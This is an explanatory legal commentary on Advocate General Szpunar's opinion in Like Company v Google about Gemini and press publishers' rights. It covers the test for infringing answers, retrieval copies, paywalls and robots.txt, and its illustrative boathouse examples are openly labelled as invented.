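# Reactions to the Advocate General's opinion on Google Gemini and press publishers' rights (Like Company v Google)

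## The case, the rights at stake and the opinion

*Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25) is a lawsuit about whether a chatbot may use news articles to answer users' questions. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that can fetch web pages while composing an answer. A Hungarian court will decide the suit, but it first asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, how to interpret the relevant EU law. The case is the first before the CJEU to deal with generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request.

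Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives a reasoned, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he described the publishers' complaint that chatbot companies take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may then replace the articles, which costs publishers revenue and may threaten their survival. Reuters, in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026), reported that online media have already lost traffic this way and that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees.

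### The parties and the four questions

Like Company operates several web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which carries free news about the area around Lake Balaton. The company relies on advertising, and according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), that income depends on how many people visit each site. So even though the articles are free, the company loses income when someone gets the story from a chatbot and never clicks through.

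The defendant, Google Ireland Limited, belongs to the Alphabet group and supplies Gemini (formerly Bard) to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Like Company accuses it of continuously copying its articles and making them available to the public through the chatbot between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. These dates come from the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026). The Court's 2025 summary gave the end date as 7 February 2024.

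The company submitted one chatbot answer as an example, a summary of a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Its lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the judges that the answer only illustrated a wider practice, Courthouse News reported in *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. At the hearing, the company also complained about AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Szpunar's opinion concerns online chatbots.

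The Hungarian court, the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, used a procedure called a preliminary reference. A national judge pauses a case, puts questions of EU law to the CJEU and then applies the answers to the facts. Its four questions reached Luxembourg on 3 April 2025. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Does a chatbot communicate a press article to the public when its answer displays text partly identical to a publisher's web page, and long enough for the press publishers' right to cover it? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns?
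2. Does training a chatbot's language model amount to reproduction, meaning the making of a copy?
3. If it does, does the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, allow it?
4. When a user's instruction quotes or refers to a press article and the chatbot displays some or all of that article, has the chatbot's provider made a reproduction?

Questions 1 and 4 concern the output Gemini gives users, while questions 2 and 3 concern how Google built the underlying model, a different activity at a different time. Before the opinion was published, the European Copyright Society, a group of independent copyright scholars, complained that the reference mixed up the two activities and used "chatbot", "large language model" and "search engine" interchangeably. The society asked the Court to be cautious and to take questions 1 and 4 together if it answered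 at all.

Google denies that the answers copy the articles or make them available to anyone new, arguing that every internet user could already read them on the publisher's site. It also argues that the displayed text is too short for the right to apply and that, if the Court disagrees, the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining cover it. Google says most of the dolphin answer was "hallucination", text that the chatbot made up. At the hearing on 10 March 2026, its lawyers stressed that Gemini builds sentences from probabilities, so an answer may resemble an existing text without the system having copied it. One of them, Albrecht Conrad, conceded under questioning that such a system might reproduce existing text, but said there was no evidence that it had done so here.

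Like Company replies that the answers went well beyond a short extract, and that letting a search engine list its pages did not mean agreeing to other uses of them. The European Commission urged the judges to consider training and output separately. A Grand Chamber of fifteen judges heard the case.

### The press publishers' right

Like Company relies on Article 15(1) of EU Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market, which created a newer and narrower right than copyright. The company confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in its articles, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

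The EU legislature created the press publishers' right because publishers' income had fallen sharply as readers and advertisers moved online. The CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), a press release on an earlier Szpunar opinion about the same right, describes a "drastic reduction" in revenues that put the publishers' role in democratic societies at risk. Publishers who wanted to sue over copying also had to show that they had acquired the rights in each article from the journalist who wrote it. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, note that the contracts did not always make this clear. The new right lets publishers sue without that proof.

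Article 15(1) gives the right to publishers of press publications established in an EU member state. It covers "the online use of their press publications by information society service providers", which roughly means companies that offer services over the internet on request. Bonadio and colleagues, who side with Google on most of the questions in a study it funded, accept that Gemini is such a service. A press publication is a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing. It must form an item within a newspaper, magazine or regularly updated site under a single title, aim to inform the general public, and appear under a service provider's editorial responsibility and control.

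For such uses, the publisher may permit or forbid reproduction and making available to the public, two concepts the directive takes from the older Directive 2001/29. Reproduction means copying, directly or indirectly, temporarily or permanently, in whole or in part. Making available to the public means giving people access to the material at a place and time they each choose, as a website does. Both concepts also apply in ordinary copyright law, so the Court's reading of them here could matter to novelists and photographers as well as newspapers.

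The right under Article 15(1) does not cover private or non-commercial uses by individual users, so a person who asks Gemini for a summary out of curiosity does not infringe it, whether or not the company supplying the summary does. It also excludes hyperlinks and "individual words or very short extracts", for which the directive sets no numerical limit. Like Company argues that a service may take the headline at most, and that "very short" should not be measured against the length of the article, since a small fraction of a long piece can still do a lot of damage. Under Article 15(4), the right expires two years after publication, counted from the following 1 January, so the dolphin article lost its protection at the end of 2025 and the dispute over it is about past use.

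These limits suited a search engine that showed a headline, a line or two of text and a link. A chatbot may write several paragraphs and leave the reader with little reason to follow any link. In Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), Philipp Hacker identified the core of the case as how the right applies to a summary, as opposed to a list of search results.

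### How Gemini comes to use an article

The technique at issue is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), also called grounding. It lets a chatbot discuss events more recent than the data used to build it. Bonadio and colleagues describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A user types a question. The system places it, with the earlier conversation, in the "context window", a working memory that serves that conversation only.
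2. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. In Gemini's case these go to Google Search.
3. The system fetches the pages or passages that look most relevant, from a search index or from the web.
4. It copies those passages into the context window beside the question. The copy is temporary and the user does not see it.
5. The model writes an answer piece by piece, relying both on its general command of language and on the passages in front of it. It may add links to its sources.

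Two of these steps may involve copying. The system may make a technical copy when it fetches and processes the article, and the answer may reproduce part of the article. Szpunar examines the two separately, and whether the article is behind a paywall matters mainly for the first.

Training happens earlier. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, removes duplicates and errors, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then predicts token after token, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. This stage also involves temporary copies. The finished model is a very large set of numbers rather than a browsable archive, although models sometimes memorise passages, especially ones that occur many times in the data. One local news story makes almost no difference to the trained model,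 whereas in retrieval a single story can supply nearly everything in the answer.

The timing makes retrieval a much likelier explanation than training for Gemini's answer about the dolphin article, but doesn't quite prove it. Bonadio and colleagues say the article cannot have been in the training data, because the data for Gemini 1.0 ended in February 2023 and the article appeared that July. That follows if Gemini 1.0 wrote the answer, which they assume. But in Rijo's account of the opinion, an unknown user asked the question at an unspecified later date, and the claim period runs for almost a year. Szpunar, too, writes only that Gemini has "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer queries. The Hungarian court has to establish what the software did.

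The distinction between retrieval and training matters legally because Article 15(1) covers only the *online use* of press publications. In Szpunar's analysis, retrieval is an online use and training is not.

### What the Advocate General proposed

The opinion is unusually long, as Szpunar admits in his introduction. Rijo counts 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes, while Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 239 points. Its main results are these:

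- A chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's reproduction right by either of two routes. One is access: the chatbot reached the article by getting around effective technical barriers, such as a paywall or a block on automated copying. The other is the answer, if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.
- Facts are free. The right protects the way an article tells its story and gives nobody a monopoly on the news.
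- As a rule, the provider also infringes the right of making available if its chatbot's answers systematically reuse the form of expression to that degree.
- A publisher who leaves articles open to all readers does not thereby consent to a chatbot's use of them.
- The provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.
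- The Court should reject the two training questions as inadmissible. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use in any case.
- If the Court does take up training, the text and data mining exception generally permits it, subject to conditions that include the publisher's power to opt out.

The CJEU's press release describes access and the answer as two "factors" on which infringement depends, which could be read as requiring a publisher to prove both. Rijo and Schrepel each read them as alternatives, so that one is enough. Their reading makes better sense for a site like balatonkornyeke.hu, which has no paywall to get around. If both conditions had to be met, publishers of open sites would have hardly any protection against chatbots.

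The Advocate General rejected Google's argument from consent and accepted that even a paraphrase can infringe. But according to Rijo, he thought the dolphin answer, the only example in the file, probably does not meet his test. Like Company could therefore win on what the law means and still lose its case in Hungary.

### What the opinion is worth

An Advocate General works independently of the parties and proposes a solution, which the judges are free to reject. The Star's *EU's top court adviser sides with Italy in Meta Platforms dispute* (2025) says the Court follows the majority of such recommendations, though it gives no figure. Judges who accept an Advocate General's result may still reach it by different reasoning, which matters a lot in this case. A test based on whether the reader can do without the original would produce different results in other cases from one based on the number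 of matching words, even if both led to the same outcome for the dolphin answer.

Szpunar's remarks on training deserve less weight than the rest of his opinion. He warns that on the hypothetical questions he sometimes gives "a provisional view only", which he may refine in later cases. He also advises the judges to find the training questions inadmissible. If they agree, they will not answer those questions, and no ruling in this case will support his view that training is generally lawful.

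The judges began deliberating after the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. The Court has not announced a date for the judgment. At the time of the hearing, Courthouse News expected the opinion on 3 September and the judgment several months later, but the opinion came two months late. The law firm Stephenson Harwood had already written in *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* that a ruling was unlikely before 2027.

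After the Court gives its judgment, the case will return to the Budapest court, which must apply the Court's interpretation to Gemini's answers and decide who wins. That interpretation will also bind courts elsewhere in the EU that face a similar problem, which is why a dispute over a lakeside news site attracted attention well outside Hungary.

### Who responded in November 2026

Journalists responded first. Reuters called the opinion a setback for Google, while Rijo wrote on the same day that its conclusions "cut both ways". Rijo's description is more accurate, given the passages on training and on the dolphin answer. A day later, McDermott (2026) reported the opinion for intellectual property professionals in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*. Longer commentary took about two weeks to appear. Schrepel mostly set aside the copyright analysis and criticized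 the economics, particularly the assumption that publishers can bargain with Google. In *Beyond AI News Summaries*, Fernández Carballo (2026) considered the opinion a significant step in applying EU copyright law to generative AI.

Hacker, the European Copyright Society, and Bonadio and colleagues all wrote before 3 November. They addressed the questions the Hungarian court had referred without having seen the Advocate General's answers.

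| Date (2026) | Who | Capacity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Reuters | News agency | News report: a setback for Google |
| 3 November | Rijo | Founder of PPC Land, a news site on digital marketing | Detailed report: gains for both sides |
| 4 November | McDermott | Writer for IPWatchdog, a news site on intellectual property | News report on the limits for AI summaries |
| 16 November | Schrepel | Scholar of competition law, in his own newsletter | Critique of the opinion's assumptions about the market |
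| 23 November | Fernández Carballo | Guest contributor to IPWatchdog | Legal commentary: a significant development |

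## When a chatbot's answer copies an article and not only its facts

Like Company's lake site has no paywall, so its claim depends largely on what Gemini's answers contain. Under Szpunar's proposed test, a chatbot may pass on every fact in an article, but its provider needs the publisher's permission if the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, enough that a reader doesn't need the original.

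### The two elements of the test

According to the CJEU's press release, this distinction is based on the purpose of the press publishers' right, which is to protect the investment in producing a press publication, not the news itself. Recital 57 in the directive's preamble also excludes "mere facts" from the right.

The test combines recognisability and substitution. An answer is recognisable if someone comparing it with the article can tell that it follows that article's way of telling the story. It is a substitute if it leaves the reader no reason to open the article.

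An answer fails the test only if it takes more than facts from the article and also replaces the article for the reader. An answer that takes only facts can therefore be lawful even if it replaces the article completely, and one that contains a recognisable sentence can pass if the reader would still have to open the article to learn what happened.

The wording also ties substitution to recognisability. The answer has to reuse the article's expression *to such an extent* that the reader no longer needs the article. Suppose a chatbot lists all the facts of a story in its own plain sentences and adds one striking phrase from the article. The answer seems to infringe because the phrase is recognisable and the reader no longer needs the article, even though the facts alone would have been enough. If it did infringe, one borrowed phrase would turn a lawful use of facts into an unlawful one. It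 makes more sense to require that the borrowed expression itself replaces the article, and it would help if the judges said so.

Short accounts of the opinion tend to leave out one of the two elements. According to the introduction to *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, an AI provider infringes if its answer becomes a substitute for reading the article. That would also cover a purely factual answer. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a technology lawyer who commented for the newspaper, includes both elements. She sees an infringement only when an answer copies the style and layout of a text so closely that the reader can skip the source.

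*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for IT professionals, sets out the full test and adds a rule of thumb that summarising facts is allowed but retelling an article close to its text is not. A developer who followed this rule would be on the safe side, because it is slightly stricter than the test. A close retelling of one small part may still leave the reader needing the rest of the article.

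Recognisable reuse must generally also be *systematic* to fall under the right of making available. A single answer, which is all Like Company submitted, can be a reproduction but can't show that the reuse is systematic. Because chatbots compose a new answer each time, a publisher would probably have to ask the same question many times and keep the results.

### Why rewording is no defence

One gain for publishers, according to Rijo, is Szpunar's view that paraphrasing alone does not put an answer outside the scope of the law. This is because an article's form of expression includes more than its exact words. A journalist decides which scene to open with, when to reveal each fact, what to put side by side and where to stop. Those choices remain even if someone replaces every word with a synonym, and a reader who knows the article will still recognise it.

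There is also a practical reason to look beyond matching strings of words. A language model can easily reword a text, so a provider could otherwise escape the right by instructing its chatbot never to repeat a source's wording, and the answers would replace the articles just as before. The test applies to the finished answer, whatever process produced it, so it does little to help Google to call Gemini's outputs original or to stress that the model builds them from probabilities.

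Lener-Bobek writes that a chatbot may freely report an event in its own words. This is true of the facts, but a close paraphrase is in the chatbot's own words too, and it may still copy the article's expression. Her term "style" is also broader than what Szpunar has in mind. The right protects the specific expression of a particular publication, so a chatbot can imitate a newspaper's dry tone when it writes about something else.

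An article's protection depends on how much expression it contains. Two reporters who learn that a bridge will close on Monday for three weeks will write nearly the same sentence because they are reporting the same fact. A chatbot that writes a similar sentence has also taken only that fact. A long piece of reportage contains many more of its writer's choices, which a chatbot could copy. This test therefore gives a publisher of brief local news less protection than it gives a magazine.

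### The dolphin answer

On 21 July 2023, balatonkornyeke.hu reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. He said he had dreamed of this for more than 20 years. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise, in Hungarian, the site's article about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake.

Gemini's answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula that would measure 25 by 15 by 5 metres and hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt and that construction would harm the environment. According to Rijo, none of this was in the article.

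The figures are inconsistent. A pool of those dimensions holds 1,875 cubic metres. To hold 1,000, it would need an average depth of about 2.7 metres. A steeply sloping floor could explain the difference, but the model more likely produced each number because it sounded plausible.

The answer probably fails the test mainly because it contains invented material. Szpunar's opinion lists the pool, its size and the public's reception of the project as statements "finding no basis in that publication". A passage with no basis in an article can hardly reuse the way the article tells its story. In the details that Rijo reports, the answer and the article share little more than their subject, a singer who wants dolphins at Lake Balaton. The user had already supplied that subject in the question, so a model could have written much of the answer without opening the article.

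It is less clear whether the dolphin answer substitutes for the article. A reader who wants to know what balatonkornyeke.hu reported still needs the article, because the answer is wrong about it, but the reader doesn't know that and may well be satisfied. Like Company complains, according to Rzeczpospolita, that such an exhaustive answer replaced the article. A free site loses the same revenue from a missed visit whether the answer is true or false. The answer may have replaced the article if "no longer needs" describes what the reader believes, but not if it describes what the reader has learned. The result is the same on either reading, because the answer does not recognisably reuse the article's expression.

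According to the CJEU's summary, the Hungarian court asked about text "partially identical" to the publisher's web page. The dolphin answer is a poor example of such text. Szpunar's remarks on that answer are only guidance for the Hungarian court, which can compare the complete answer with the complete article.

### Four invented answers

The example in the file is so far from its source that it shows little about where the line runs. An invented article makes this easier to see. Suppose a local news site publishes the following:

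> For sixty-one years Vera Halmos has unlocked the boathouse before the gulls wake. On Friday she will lock it for the last time. The council has voted, seven to four, to sell the building to a hotel company for €2.1 million, and the rowing club, which has 140 members and no other home, must be out by March. From the jetty you can already see the surveyors' orange flags, planted in the reeds like a second, quieter regatta.

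The four answers below are also invented, and the verdicts are applications of the test rather than examples from the opinion.

Suppose a user asks whether the council has sold the boathouse, and the chatbot replies, "Yes. The council voted seven to four to sell it to a hotel company." The answer is lawful, even if the user no longer needs the article, because it contains only facts, which anyone at the meeting could have reported in much the same words.

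The chatbot merges facts from several sources and writes: "The council has sold the boathouse to a hotel company for €2.1 million. The company's planning application is for 60 rooms. The rowing club has 140 members and has to leave by March, and a club across the lake has offered it space." Most readers would now skip the article, since the answer contains more news. The answer is still lawful, because it leaves out the caretaker, the gulls and the regatta, and nobody could tell from the wording which site the price came from.

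The chatbot closely paraphrases the article and keeps its order: "Vera Halmos has opened the boathouse before dawn for 61 years, and this Friday she closes it for good. Councillors sold it to a hotel firm for €2.1 million, by seven votes to four. The club's 140 rowers have nowhere else to go and need to leave by March. Orange survey markers already stand among the reeds, like a silent regatta of their own."

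The answer shares few strings of words with the article, but it opens with the same woman, follows the same order and ends on the same image. It also gives readers no reason to go back to the article. It probably infringes. Without its first and last sentences, the answer would be much closer to a list of facts, and it would be hard to say whether it infringed.

If the chatbot prints all four sentences of the article word for word, it meets both parts of the test and its provider needs permission. Taken literally, the test allows it to print only the first two without permission. Anyone would recognise them, but the reader would still need the article to learn why Halmos is locking the boathouse.

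Copyright could lead to a different result for those two sentences. Hacker, writing in Verfassungsblog before the opinion, pointed to the *Infopaq* ruling, in which the Court held that even eleven words may be a reproduction if they reflect originality. The article's first sentence has thirteen words. The journalist might therefore have a copyright claim over an extract for which the publisher has no claim under Szpunar's test.

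### A test for one right or for copyright in general

Much of the commentary treats the case as one about copyright. McDermott's headline for IPWatchdog refers to "copyright limits" for AI news summaries, and Fernández Carballo, on the same site, places the opinion within EU copyright law. The label is loose but not wrong, since Szpunar himself calls the press publishers' right "copyright-related". But it obscures the difficult question of whether the test also applies to ordinary copyright.

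On 4 March 2026, Mezei, Kretschmer, Margoni, Peukert and Quintais posted a comment by the European Copyright Society on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, a site where specialists discuss copyright law. The society asked the judges to be cautious. It found the publisher's complaint plausible and saw the case as a chance for the Court to "develop an infringement test for AI outputs", but warned that the implications could be far-reaching.

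Szpunar has now proposed such a test, and the boathouse article shows why caution is sensible. Under *Infopaq*, a copyright owner does not have to prove that readers can do without the original. If the Court made substitution part of the meaning of "reproduction" everywhere, a novelist could lose protection against a chatbot that prints two pages of a novel, because readers would still need the rest of the book. If the Court confined substitution to the press publishers' right, "reproduction" would mean one thing for newspapers and another for novels. That would also be awkward, because recital 57 gives the press right the same scope as the older reproduction right for online uses by such services. The Court can avoid both results by explaining that substitution helps determine when an answer has gone beyond facts and very short extracts, but does not change the definition of reproduction.

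### Objections to the test

An obvious complaint is that the test is vague. An editor will recognise an article's structure in a paraphrase that a casual reader would never connect with it. Readers also need different things from an article. Someone who only wants the result of the council vote can stop after one line, while someone who enjoys the writing will want the whole article however good the summary is. So a provider can't easily tell in advance which of its answers are lawful.

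A numerical limit would be clearer, but software could stay just below it, and a count of matching words would miss the paraphrase that ends on the silent regatta. EU law also has some experience with recognisability, since the Court held in *Pelham* (2019) that a musician who alters a sample until the ear can no longer recognise it has not reproduced the recording. The judges could reduce the uncertainty by specifying whose view counts, for instance that of an average reader who asked the question. Cornelißen suggests that providers limit the length of borrowed passages and check answers against the original. Those checks can detect overlap, but they can't establish whether a reader still needs the article, so most of the vagueness concerns substitution.

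Testing whether the reader still needs the original leaves a gap when a chatbot copies only part of an article. If it reproduces half of a long investigation word for word, the answer seems to pass, because the reader may still need the other half. But Article 15(1) covers reproduction "in part" and exempts only individual words and very short extracts, and half an investigation is neither. The best solution is to judge the reader's need by the question asked. If a user asks about a minister's role in a scandal and the chatbot prints the article's whole section on the minister, the user no longer needs the original for that purpose. The press release slightly supports this reading, because the CJEU describes the systematic use of an article in terms of users' queries about it. Without some such reading, the test would protect long articles less than short ones, which can't be the intention.

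The dolphin example also invites the complaint that Google benefits from Gemini's mistakes, because a worse summary carries less legal risk. But Article 15 does not regulate accuracy, and an answer that makes up its content takes little of the publisher's work, even if the publisher loses a visit. A site whose reputation suffers because a chatbot attributes false reports to it would have to complain under other rules. Errors also do not excuse copying. If a chatbot closely retold the boathouse article and added an invented paragraph about dolphins, it would still have retold the article.

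Schrepel questions the evidence for the opinion's claims about the market. He counts 34 such claims and finds that 18 cite nothing. Among the sources for the rest, he finds only one relevant measurement, a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click, and Google disputes it. At point 233, Szpunar suggests that chatbot answers may foster synergy with the press rather than substitution. That seems inconsistent with a test that gives substitution so much weight.

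The criticism weakens Szpunar's claim that his solution is fair to both sides more than it weakens the test itself. A judge can compare one answer with one article and see what a reader could still learn from the article, and figures for the whole market would not settle that. But if the judges took "no longer needs" to mean what readers actually do, Like Company would have to show that people who saw an answer stayed away from its site, and it can't see who reads Gemini's answers.

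For publishers, the most serious objection is that the test allows answers that take only facts. It allows the merged answer about the boathouse, which would keep most readers away from the article. The publisher paid a reporter to find out the price and the date that the chatbot passed on, and it loses as much advertising as if the chatbot had copied every word.

The best defence of the test is that nobody should own the news. Newspapers constantly report facts that a competitor found first, and a publisher who could forbid this could also decide who may discuss an event. Schrepel is otherwise critical, but he accepts as standard Szpunar's premise that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. Szpunar also warns in his introduction that intellectual property law can address "only a small fraction" of what AI will bring about.

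This defence is legally convincing, but it does not answer the economic complaint. It also lets providers comply easily by making their chatbots write flat, factual prose. Cornelißen already advises developers to summarise facts and link to the source instead of repeating longer passages. If Google does the same, publishers could win on the law and get no more visitors than before. A publisher who also wants to prevent factual summaries has to stop the chatbot from fetching the article.

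## Paywalls, blocked crawlers and the copies made during retrieval

Under Szpunar's proposal, a chatbot provider infringes the press publishers' right if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, even if its answers contain only facts. The main example in the CJEU's press release is a chatbot that gets around effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict access to an article or its extraction (automated copying, or scraping).

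Rijo and Schrepel both reduce this route to circumvention. The press release is slightly broader, because it refers to unlawful access in general and gives circumvention as the main example. The difference would matter if a chatbot found a subscribers-only article on a pirate site, where there is no paywall to circumvent. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar rules out both circumvention and obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, for training. It would be strange if a chatbot could use those sources for retrieval.

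### Why some retrieval copies are free

If the answer contains only facts, any infringement must come from a copy made during retrieval, such as the one in the context window. That copy is not exempt merely because it is temporary. Szpunar says such "technical reproductions" are "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances.

Whether the provider needs permission to copy an article appears to depend on how the chatbot accessed it and what the chatbot then wrote. So if the article is open to everyone and the answer only reports its facts, the provider may copy the whole article during retrieval without permission.

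For open articles, then, whether a copy is legal depends on what the model writes afterwards. Copyright lawyers usually assess an AI system's input and output separately. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) had already asked after the March hearing whether that division was ending, and called one of Szpunar's lines of questioning "particularly problematic".

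One of the two exceptions Google relies on already makes the lawfulness of a copy depend on the use it enables. Article 5(1) of Directive 2001/29 permits temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no economic significance of their own. Their only purpose must be to enable a lawful use or a transmission between others. Article 15(3) of Directive 2019/790 extends this exception to the press publishers' right. If the answer is lawful, the copy in the context window enables a lawful use and can be exempt. If the answer unlawfully retells the article, the copy can't be justified on that ground.

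The Court has reasoned similarly before. In a 2012 order about Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring firm, it accepted that temporary copies made to help people write summaries of newspaper articles served a lawful use, since no law restricted writing such summaries. The order predates the press publishers' right, but Szpunar's view that facts are free supports a similar conclusion. In *Filmspeler* (2017), the Court refused to apply the exception for temporary copies to those made while people knowingly streamed pirated films. That would explain why unlawful access matters even when the answer is harmless.

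Google's other defence is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of Directive 2019/790. It covers copies of "lawfully accessible" works made for automated analysis "in order to generate information", which arguably includes copies made when a system reads an article to answer a question. Because access must be lawful, a chatbot that got around a paywall could not rely on this exception either.

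The choice between the two exceptions matters to open sites because only the text and data mining exception lets a publisher opt out. If the judges rely on it, a publisher could make the retrieval copy unlawful by reserving its rights in machine-readable form, even if the answer is purely factual, whereas a reservation would have no effect on retrieval under the exception for temporary copies. The press release does not list a reservation among the factors for retrieval, so the temporary-copy explanation fits Szpunar's result better. But a search index keeps text for much longer than a conversation lasts, and it would be hard to call that copy transient. If Gemini works from an index, Google needs another justification for the indexed copy.

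### What counts as a barrier

Szpunar requires the technical measure to be effective. Article 6(3) of Directive 2001/29 uses the same word, and under it a measure is effective when the rightholder controls the use of a work through an access control or another protective process that achieves its aim. "Effective" seems to mean that the measure keeps ordinary visitors, or ordinary crawlers, away from the text. It can't mean unbeatable, because then nobody could ever circumvent an effective measure.

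The table applies that idea to four common arrangements. Only the verdict on the full paywall comes directly from the press release.

| Barrier | How it works | Does getting past it make access unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Login wall or full paywall | The server sends the article only to registered or paying readers | Yes for a paywall, and very probably for a login wall |
| Metered paywall | Anyone may read a few articles before the site asks for payment | Probably, once the free allowance is used up |
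| Server-side block on bots | People can read the article, but the server refuses crawlers it recognises | Probably, as a measure against extraction |
| Robots.txt | A file asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages, which the server would still send them | Probably not by itself |

Although a login wall need not involve payment, Cornelißen advises developers to treat login areas like paywalls and scraping blocks, as barriers a retrieval bot may not get around. That is sensible, since the test is whether a measure restricts access, not whether the publisher charges for it. A harder case is a subscriber who asks an AI assistant to summarise an article they have already opened. The subscriber had lawful access, so the publisher would have to argue that the subscription did not extend to the assistant.

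A metered paywall gives each visitor a limited number of free articles, so the same article can be open to one visitor and closed to another. A system that fetches a single article may be using that allowance. But a chatbot serves millions of people, and if it treated each request as a first visit, it could read the entire site without ever reaching the limit. The publisher meant the allowance as a sample for one reader, so a court could reasonably say that a provider who exploits it on that scale has got around the paywall. The publisher would have a weaker case over any single article.

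The server-side block is the most useful of these for a site like balatonkornyeke.hu. The site could stay free for human readers while restricting extraction, which the press release mentions alongside access. Rijo says the route covers "a block on bots", and Schrepel refers to measures that restrict scraping. If they are right, an advertising-funded publisher can gain the protection of the access route without charging anyone. However, blocking Google's bots may also affect how the site appears in search.

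Robots.txt is the most doubtful case. It gives crawlers instructions but doesn't stop those that ignore them. Schrepel quotes from point 227 of the opinion, where Szpunar mentions "a protocol such as 'Robots.txt' or other measures designed to block those bots". The word "other" suggests that he regards robots.txt as a blocking measure too. However, he is discussing whether open publication amounts to consent, and a measure can be designed to block bots without being effective.

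The Court's judgment in *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021) supports the same conclusion. The Court held that a rightholder who wants to restrict its consent to other websites embedding a work must use effective technical measures, partly because individual users might otherwise struggle to find out what the rightholder wanted. A publisher could answer that this reason hardly applies to a crawler, which can simply read robots.txt. That is a good argument for making crawlers respect the file, but it concerns the publisher's wishes, and the access route as Szpunar frames it depends on a barrier.

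For training, Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to reserve rights. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new shared robots.txt signal against AI training, but adds that the signal does not cover grounding. A publisher that adopts only that signal has therefore not asked chatbots to stop retrieving its articles.

Many publishers with paywalls let search engines read the full text so that people can find their articles by searching. According to Schrepel, Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. If Gemini answers from text that a publisher opened to Google only for search, Google has not circumvented the paywall, but the publisher never agreed to this use. The broader wording, unlawful access, might cover this case. If the judges refer only to circumvention, Google could have an advantage over chatbot companies that publishers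 have no reason to let in.

### The same answer from a paywalled and an open article

The invented boathouse article from the previous section shows how much access matters. A user asks what is happening to the boathouse, and the chatbot replies, "The council voted seven to four to sell it to a hotel company for €2.1 million. The rowing club has to leave by March."

Suppose the article is open to both people and crawlers. The system copies the entire article into its context window, but the model uses only the facts in its answer. The chatbot had lawful access, and the answer does not reuse the article's form of expression. Under Szpunar's proposal, the publisher cannot object to the answer and, it seems, cannot object to the copy either.

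If the article is behind a paywall and the chatbot gets around it to give the same answer, the answer still does not reproduce the article. But the copy in the context window is now legally relevant, and the provider has infringed the publisher's right. There would be no infringement if the provider had paid for access under a licence that allowed this use. If the chatbot had retold the article closely, the provider would have infringed the right with or without a paywall.

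Restricting access lets a publisher prevent factual summaries of its own articles, which it can't do under the test for answers. It still can't prevent the chatbot from reporting the news. If a rival covers the council meeting on an open site, the chatbot can give the same two sentences from that report, even if the rival read the story behind the paywall and rewrote it. Restricting access is therefore most useful to a publisher with exclusive reporting, and mainly until someone else picks up the story.

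The paywalled publisher and the open one both lose a visit, so treating them differently needs a justification. Schrepel reports that Szpunar claims, at point 234, that chatbots which circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. The claim about the threat is plausible, because a paywalled publisher sells the access that the chatbot took. The claim about value is weaker, because a user may find the facts behind a paywall more valuable than those on an open page, since they are harder to get elsewhere. A better reason for the distinction is that the paywalled publisher has set a restriction that a machine can detect and comply with, and the provider has chosen to circumvent it.

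Some coverage did not mention this route to infringement. In the introductory summary of Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, the lesson is that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. A developer who did only that could still infringe at the retrieval stage. Cornelißen's advice is more complete because it covers both the wording of answers and the barriers to accessing the source.

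### Proving how the chatbot reached the article

A publisher that argues access was unlawful has to show what happened on computers it does not control. The chatbot's answer alone is poor evidence. The chatbot may have invented it, as Gemini did with much of the dolphin answer, and even an accurate answer may come from a rival's report, an authorised copy on another site or text that the user pasted into the chat.

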